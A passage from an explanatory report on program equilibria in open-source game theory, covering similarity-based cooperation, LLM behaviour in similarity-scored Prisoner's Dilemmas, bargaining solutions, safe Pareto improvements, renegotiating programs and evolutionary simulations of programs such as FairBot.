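More elaborate simulation does restore some other equilibria. In another of their examples, player 1 has $3 and can either keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 (the fair choice) or keeps everything (the greedy one). If player 1's program simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation is fair, player 2 can profit by being greedy a quarter of the time. Player 1 then sends the money with probability 3/4, and player 2 gets an average of $3 when it arrives, for an overall average of $2.25, compared with $2 from always being fair. If player 1's program instead simulates player 2 twice and sends the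 money only if both simulations are fair, player 2 cannot gain by being greedy. Player 1's program can run player 2's repeatedly without starting an endless chain of simulations because player 2's program is just "be fair" and simulates nobody.

### Which equilibria disappear

In the pirates' game, the lost equilibrium is mutual cooperation, the one the players would most want to keep. It gives all three the same payoff, and every other outcome is worse for at least one of them. All the equilibria of the original game remain, as in any program game. In one, all three pirates hire lawyers and get 9 each. In another, pirates 1 and 2 defect and get 14 each, while pirate 3 gets nothing, whatever pirate 3 does.

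In dividing ten, by contrast, most of the lost outcomes are wasteful. Suppose two simulating programs aim for claims of 1 and 1. Player 2 can switch to a program that claims 9 half the time and 1 otherwise, again using a random number that stays fixed across simulations. Player 1's program detects the switch at most half the time, and whether it does is independent of what player 2 actually claims. When the switch goes undetected, player 2 gets an average of 5, so player 2 gets an average of at least 2.5 overall by switching, compared with 1 otherwise.

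Cooper and colleagues' general condition implies that their programs cannot sustain a pair of fixed claims if the unclaimed amount exceeds the smaller share. This excludes 39 of the 54 wasteful pairs that Tennenholtz's programs add to the game. A pair such as 4 and 5 survives, since a player who risks a share of 4 or 5 to gain 1 more will lose on average. All eleven efficient splits also survive, because they leave nothing more to claim, so the players can still disagree about which split to choose.

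Limiting programs to private randomness rules out almost none of the equilibrium payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. Cooper and colleagues proved that in games with this property, private randomness is enough to sustain every payoff combination that players can produce by randomising independently and that gives each player more than their minimax payoff. These include the payoffs when one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time.

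Whether an equilibrium survives depends on how much a player gains from an occasional defection and how much the others can lower that player's payoff in response when each detects the defection separately. Neither amount depends directly on whether the outcome is fair. Restricting programs to simulation without shared randomness therefore removes wasteful equilibria in one game, fair cooperative equilibria in another and almost none in a third.

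### Seeing only how similar the opponent is

Oesterheld told Filan that there might be fewer equilibria if programs had less information about each other, perhaps only one more than in the base game. But less information can also remove good equilibria. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, greater transparency let players sustain more cooperation in equilibrium.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers programs, called policies, that observe a single number measuring how different the two policies are. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the policies might have other evidence of how similar they are, such as a shared code base.

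The simplest example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player picks a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the observed difference is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and separately for each player. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first policy cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

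If both players choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate. A player who lowers their threshold by a small amount *d* defects with probability 2*d*, because the threshold falls by *d* and the gap grows by *d*. The opponent defects with probability *d*, because only the gap has changed. The player gains 2*d* from their own defections and loses 3*d* from the opponent's, so lowering the threshold leaves them worse off by *d*.

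This game still has infinitely many equilibria, because any threshold from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium if both players choose it. With a shared threshold *t*, each policy cooperates with probability *t* and each player gets 1 + 2*t*, which ranges from 1 for mutual defection to 3 for full cooperation. But these equilibria all give the two players equal payoffs, and both players prefer full cooperation, so there is no longer a conflict over who exploits whom.

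If the players fail to coordinate, one of them can still do worse than under mutual defection. For example, if player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 1/2, player 1 cooperates half the time and player 2 never does, so player 1 gets 0.5 and player 2 gets 2.5.

The result also depends on the measure of difference. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved another folk theorem, which shows that every individually rational outcome is an equilibrium under some measure. A measure can sustain a lopsided outcome by returning "similar" only when each player submits the policy for their own role, and "different" otherwise, even if the two policies are identical.

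Their uniqueness theorem excludes such measures. It applies to symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, and to threshold policies. The measure must meet three conditions:

- It treats the two players alike.
- No policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does.
- A player can look as different as possible while playing any strategy, so a high reading reveals nothing about what that player will do.

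Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for both. If an equilibrium is Pareto efficient, no other equilibrium gives either player more, and all Pareto-efficient equilibria have the same payoffs. The reason, roughly, is that a player who got less than the other could copy the other's policy. The two policies would then look at least as similar as before, and the other player would respond at least as cooperatively.

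The theorem shows that the best equilibrium is fair, but mutual defection remains a worse equilibrium. The theorem is therefore weaker than Oesterheld suggested when he described these results to Filan as a way to get only good equilibria. Equilibria of the base game survive under every measure if players can submit policies that ignore the measure. The theorem does not cover dividing ten, where the value of a claim depends on what the other player claims. The paper shows that uniqueness can fail without the condition on payoffs. Someone also has to choose the measure, and the folk theorem shows that this choice can matter as much as choosing the outcome directly.

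### Learning to cooperate with similar opponents

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could find the cooperative equilibria. They used a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are complicated functions that a network must learn. A network can also cooperate to any degree. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect. The two networks took turns adjusting to maximize their own payoffs against each other.

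Starting from random networks, all 26 runs ended close to mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.257. The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against its own copy and against randomly generated opponents. After this, 26 of 28 runs ended in partly cooperative equilibria. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, well short of full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average, so they were nearly equal, as the theorem would suggest. The networks had cooperated almost fully after pretraining but then unlearned some of that cooperation. Which equilibrium they reached depended on how they started, and both players had to start suitably to reach a partly cooperative one.

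Language models respond to similarity without such preparation, though not all in the same way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they were playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent with a given similarity score. Six always defected at a score of 0% and cooperated fully once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in 70% of trials, and went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score. In further tests, the Claude and Gemini models responded even to scores that were random noise.

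To explain the cooperative models, Kundu and colleagues propose a different equilibrium concept, in which a player considering a change of strategy expects a similar opponent to make the same change with probability *b*. If *b* is 0, the concept is the same as Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating gives up 1 and expects to gain 3*b*. If *b* exceeds 1/3, mutual defection is therefore unstable, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

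This concept eliminates the bad equilibrium, but only for players who treat their own choice as evidence about the opponent's. A player who takes the opponent's program as given would still defect against a defector. If two exact copies (*b* equal to 1) divide ten, each would have to claim 5. But the definition considers only outcomes in which all players use the same strategy, so it excludes a split such as 7 and 3 from the start.

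## Proposals for choosing among the equilibria

Most games still have several equilibria even when programs are limited in what they can do or see, so some researchers have proposed ways to choose among them. Programs could follow a formula from bargaining theory, respond mildly to opponents with different ideas of fairness, or renegotiate when their first attempt fails. An equilibrium could also emerge from a process in which successful programs spread.

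### Writing a bargaining solution into the programs

Economists have formulas that pick a single outcome from a bargaining problem. The best known is John Nash's, from 1950. If player *i* gets *d*ᵢ when the players fail to agree, the Nash solution is the feasible outcome that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where neither player may get less than *d*ᵢ. In dividing ten, failure gives both players 0. The product is 25 for the even split, 24 for 6 and 4, and 21 for 7 and 3, so the Nash solution is 5 and 5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with mutual defection as the failure point, mutual cooperation gives 2 × 2 = 4. The arrangement where one player cooperates only 60% of the time gives 2.4 × 0.8 = 1.92. Two programs that compute the Nash solution and take it as their target outcome will therefore agree in both games, and either text comparison or Löb's theorem can enforce the result.

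The players agree on a split only if both use the same formula. Suppose that player 1 values money in proportion to its amount, while player 2 is risk-averse and values an amount *m* at √*m*. Among the whole-number splits of 10, the Nash product is now highest at 7 and 3 (about 12.12, against 12 for 6 and 4). Another formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives both players the same fraction of their maximum value. The closest split is 6 and 4, which gives player 1 60% of their maximum and player 2 63%. Player 1 therefore prefers Nash's formula, and player 2 prefers the other. If each writes their preferred formula into a program that punishes any departure from its target, both programs claim 10 and both players get nothing. *The Commitment Races problem* describes the same failure on a larger scale. Two agents have each resolved to punish bullies, but one thinks bullying means demanding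 more than the Nash solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the threshold, and they end up at war.

Jesse Clifton, a researcher who has worked on bargaining failures at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that players have to coordinate on, among other things, a solution and an equilibrium that enforces it. Two developers could each build a program that treats its own copies fairly, and the two programs could still do very badly against each other, so examining one program in isolation is not enough.

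The other is beliefs. A program's text may not reveal its owner's private information, such as how risk-averse the owner is. Player 2 in the example above would gain by pretending to value money in proportion to its amount, since this would raise player 2's share under the Nash solution from 3 to 5. Players who allow for such private information must assign probabilities to it, and if their probabilities differ, this can lead to disaster even when everyone reasons well. Suppose a threatener demands 3 from a target who would lose 10 if the threat were carried out. The target should pay only if the chance that the threat is genuine exceeds 30%. If the target puts that chance at 20%, but the threatener believes the target puts it at 50%, the threatener will commit to the threat and the target will refuse to pay.

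One reply is that programs could commit to a set of acceptable solutions, and to a procedure for forming shared beliefs, instead of a single formula. This helps players who would accept either formula but wrote down different ones. But players can also use their choice of set to bargain. If both programs accept both formulas and toss a coin between them, player 1 gets 6.5 on average. If player 1 removes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from its set, it gets 7. Player 2 has the same reason to remove Nash's, and if both do so, they have no acceptable formula in common.

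### Accepting unfair splits some of the time

A program that refuses every unfair split fails to reach agreement over small disagreements about fairness, while one that accepts every split encourages greedy demands. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under the fair one. In a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player who considers 12 points each to be fair should refuse 11 for themselves and 13 for the opponent. The player can accept 10 for themselves and 11 for the opponent, because the opponent then loses a point by insisting on a different standard.

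Programs can apply the rule by randomising. If a player thinks the opponent's fair share is *f* and the opponent claims a larger amount *x*, the player's program accepts with probability just below *f*/*x*, so the opponent gets slightly less than *f* on average. For example, when dividing ten, a player who thinks 5 is fair responds to a claim of 7 by claiming 3 with probability just under 5/7, and 10 otherwise. The opponent averages just under 5 and so gains nothing by asking for 7. The player averages about 2.14, which is well below the 5 from an even split, but if the program punished every mismatch, both players would get nothing.

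The article *ultimatum game* works through a milder case, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other can only accept or refuse. If the responder accepts an offer of $4 with probability 83%, the proposer gets $4.98 on average and the responder gets $3.32, so a small disagreement causes only a small loss.

The loss grows when both players are greedy. If each thinks 7 is their fair share, each thinks the other deserves only 3. When one claims 7, the other accepts with probability just under 3/7, so the first averages about 3 and the second about 1.29. Dividing ten also has no proposer and responder, so the programs need a way to decide which of them makes the claim. If they used a shared coin toss, each player would average about 2.14.

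In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each player should get what the other considers fair. If one player thinks 5 and 5 is fair and the other wants 7 for themselves and 3 for the first, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. The greedy player does about as well as under Yudkowsky's rule, and the other does better (3 instead of 2.14). If both want 7, they get 3 each. The weakness is that a player's idea of fairness affects only the opponent's payoff. Players therefore lose nothing by being stingy or threatening to be, and a spiteful player has no reason to hold back. Yudkowsky's rule wastes more but gives each player a reason, however slight, to be reasonable.

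Some inefficiency may be unavoidable. *ultimatum game* reports Armstrong's earlier proof that no bargaining solution can both always be Pareto efficient and give players no reason to misstate their preferences. Yudkowsky intended the rule to keep incentives stable while giving up as little efficiency as possible, but nobody has derived it from more basic principles.

The right acceptance probability also depends on how other responders behave. Suppose that most responders accept an offer of $3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. If more than one responder in 14 instead accepts it with probability 90%, which gives the proposer $6.30 on average, offering $3 becomes better than offering an even split, and the other responders would have to refuse more often to deter it. People appear to refuse more often than the rule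 requires. In one set of experimental results that *ultimatum game* cites, responders accepted $4 in 79% of cases but $3 in only 45%, so a proposer who offered $3 averaged $3.15.

The rule reduces the loss from disagreeing about fairness, but it takes fairness as given. Yudkowsky's post assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome, and *Cooperative Oracles*, which extends the rule to games in general, gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes from the start. If both players think that 7 and 3 is fair, the rule sustains that split in equilibrium, and it can sustain any other efficient split in the same way. The rule also deters only players who expect to face it, so someone who expects most opponents to give in will still submit "always claim 7".

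### Improving on whatever the players would have done

A safe Pareto improvement changes how players or their delegates play so that nobody ends up worse off than in the original game, however that game would have been played. It does not select among the original game's equilibria.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* introduces the idea with a story about two countries that want the same desert. Each country leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain, and can send an army or only a political leader. Sending an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so both representatives will send one. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war. They cannot predict how likely war is, because the game has several equilibria and even brilliant representatives may not settle on the same one.

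The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a standoff between two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The new game has the same structure as the original, so the representatives should make the same demands they would have made with armies. Wherever the original game would have ended in war, the new one ends in a harmless standoff. The second instruction is essential because the representatives might otherwise make demands more freely. Each instruction applies only if the other country has given the same one, which programs can check by reading each other's code.

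This argument needs no probabilities, only two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that such options don't affect their choice among the rest. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this approach to compare different games that a third party could have two people play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) extends it to improvements that rest on promises, such as a promise to disarm, where others can detect a breach by observing the game.

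When several safe improvements are available, the players still have to choose among them. For example, two players dividing ten who would otherwise get nothing could agree to replace that outcome with a split of 5 and 5, 7 and 3, or 3 and 7. Each replacement is safe, but the players disagree about which is best. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

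### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution. In its model, each player submits the program that does best given their beliefs about the opponent's program. Those beliefs may be wrong, and the model does not assume that the players reach a Nash equilibrium.

In the main example, two people arrange a meeting in one of three time slots. Slot 1 gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives 1 and 1. If they choose different slots, both get 0. Each player may believe that the other will probably give way to a program that accepts only one slot. Both then submit such programs for the slots they prefer, and the meeting never happens.

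A renegotiating program contains an ordinary program as its default. When it meets another renegotiating program, it computes the outcome the two defaults would produce. If that outcome is inefficient, it looks for an improvement that both programs accept, and if it finds none, it keeps the default outcome. In the simplest version, each program names one replacement for each inefficient outcome, so renegotiation works only if both name the same one. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable replacements. If the sets overlap, a selection function, a fixed rule shared by both programs, picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap.

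The sets can depend on the opponent's program. If they could not, and a player added slot 3 as a fallback, the selection function might choose slot 3 even when the opponent would have accepted something better.

The main theorem gives each player a payoff floor, the lowest payoff that the player gets in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In the meeting game, the floor is 1 for both players. Suppose that renegotiation would otherwise fail and leave both with 0. Player 1 can add every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1, including lotteries between slots. These additions offer player 2 nothing above the floor, so player 2 has no new reason to hold out. Player 2 can likewise add every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 1 and player 2 at least 1. Both sets include the outcome where each player gets 1, so the players meet in slot 3 or do better, without having agreed on slot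 3 beforehand.

The theorem rests on two assumptions about beliefs:

- Players are certain that opponents will not punish them for using a renegotiating program. An opponent that does not renegotiate treats such a program exactly as it would treat the default inside it.
- Players are certain that opponents will not punish them for adding the outcomes just described. An opponent may respond by accepting some of those same outcomes, but makes no other change.

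Under these assumptions, adding the outcomes never hurts a player but may not help, so the theorem also requires players to add them whenever doing so does not hurt them. Then, for any combination of programs and beliefs that leaves a player below the floor, another combination with the same beliefs gives every player at least the floor. The assumptions are plausible for opponents who respond to incentives, but they exclude an opponent who punishes flexibility as a matter of policy. The programs must also recognise each other's structure from their code, so some of the brittleness of text comparison remains.

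The value of the floor depends on the game. In dividing ten, the efficient splits include 10–0 and 0–10, so each player's floor is 0, and the theorem guarantees no more than breakdown gives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome in which one player exploits the other is efficient, so the floor is again 0, which is less than a player can secure by defecting. The floor matters when every efficient outcome gives every player something. For example, if any agreement in dividing ten also earned each player a bonus of 2, each player's floor would be 2.

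DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that the floor cannot be raised in bargaining problems, where no two players can both get their best payoffs. For any margin, however small, some beliefs satisfy the assumptions and leave every player within that margin of the floor. This holds even if the programs renegotiate for many rounds and both players gain in every round. If each player expects the other to make small concessions at first and concede almost everything in the last round, each player's best plan is to concede very little throughout. If both do so, they finish barely above the floor. For example, two players dividing ten dollars could end up with a few cents each.

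DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the selection function does not bring back the original conflict, even though some functions favour player 1 and others player 2. If two programs reach an outcome under one function, they can reach it under any other by shrinking their sets to that single outcome, so that there is only one option to select. Players should therefore expect the same results under every function and have no reason to fight over which one to use. They still have to use the same one, but this resembles agreeing on a programming language. The formal argument adds a stage at which one player names a function and the others accept it in turn, so it assumes some communication that the basic program game lacks. Players can still conflict over which sets to choose, and only the floor limits how much they can lose.

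### Letting successful programs spread

Players might also arrive at an equilibrium without reasoning their way to it, if people copy programs that do well and drop those that do badly. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this in November 2026 with replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory. Programs meet at random, and if *x*ᵢ is the share of program *i* in the population, it changes at the rate

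d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (π*ᵢ* − π̄),

where π*ᵢ* is the program's average payoff and π̄ is the average over the whole population. Programs that earn more than average become more common.

They used the eight programs whose play against one another they had worked out: CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot, CUPOD, TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot and OBot. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2, mutual defection gave each 0, and a lone defector got 3 while the cooperator got −1. Each payoff is 1 lower than in the Prisoner's Dilemma used in this report, which doesn't change the incentives.

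With fully readable code, one partly cooperative equilibrium exists besides those of full cooperation and full defection. In it, both players randomise among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, cooperate with each other with probability 11/18, and get an average payoff of 1.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit FairBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program is required in all of these equilibria.

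The simulations started from populations drawn uniformly at random from all possible mixtures of the eight programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation. In some, only FairBot survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. A population of FairBots and DefectBots shows why defection is fragile. FairBot earns 0 against DefectBot, just as DefectBot does, but earns 2 against its own copies, so its share grows from any starting point above zero. Full cooperation was also reached by 97.5% of populations with ten programs, and by 95.9% with the original eight under the opposite assumption about an unsettled question of proof length.

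This is the clearest case of a process that selects a good equilibrium, but the Prisoner's Dilemma makes the task easy because it has one obvious cooperative target. In dividing ten, suppose some programs aim for 5 and 5, others aim for 7 and 3 in favour of player 1, and programs with different targets get nothing from each other. If each program is equally likely to play either role, both types average 5 against their own kind, so whichever starts with more than half the population takes over. Even programs that aim for a wasteful 1 and 1 will drive out those that aim for 5 and 5 if the latter start with less than a sixth of the population. This kind of adaptation favours efficient targets, but which of several equally efficient targets wins depends on the starting mixture.

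### Does seeing more help?

Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much the programs could see. Instead of the opponent's code, each program received a signal giving the probability that it was facing each of the eight programs. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent that this signal removed, from 0 to 1. A program cooperated if the probability of facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full transparency reached a threshold, which they called the program's caution.

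At each level of caution, full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold fell to 0.14, or to 0.07 when the signals reflected similarities in the programs' code. With caution at 1, cooperation required full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling. The single sharp threshold depends on the assumption about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but the transition was less simple.

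On the number of equilibria, these results are compatible with Oesterheld's suggestion that seeing less could leave fewer of them. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees, the outcomes of equilibria in which nobody randomises are the same as in the base game. Seeing very little can therefore remove equilibria, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the only one that survives is mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues left open whether the set of equilibria always grows as programs see more.

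The disagreement is about which equilibria disappear, and that depends on what information the programs receive. Oesterheld had in mind signals of similarity that would preserve fair cooperation but remove the lopsided equilibria. The experiments do not test that possibility, because every equilibrium in the eight-program library gave both players the same payoff even with full transparency, so there were no lopsided equilibria for a weaker signal to remove.
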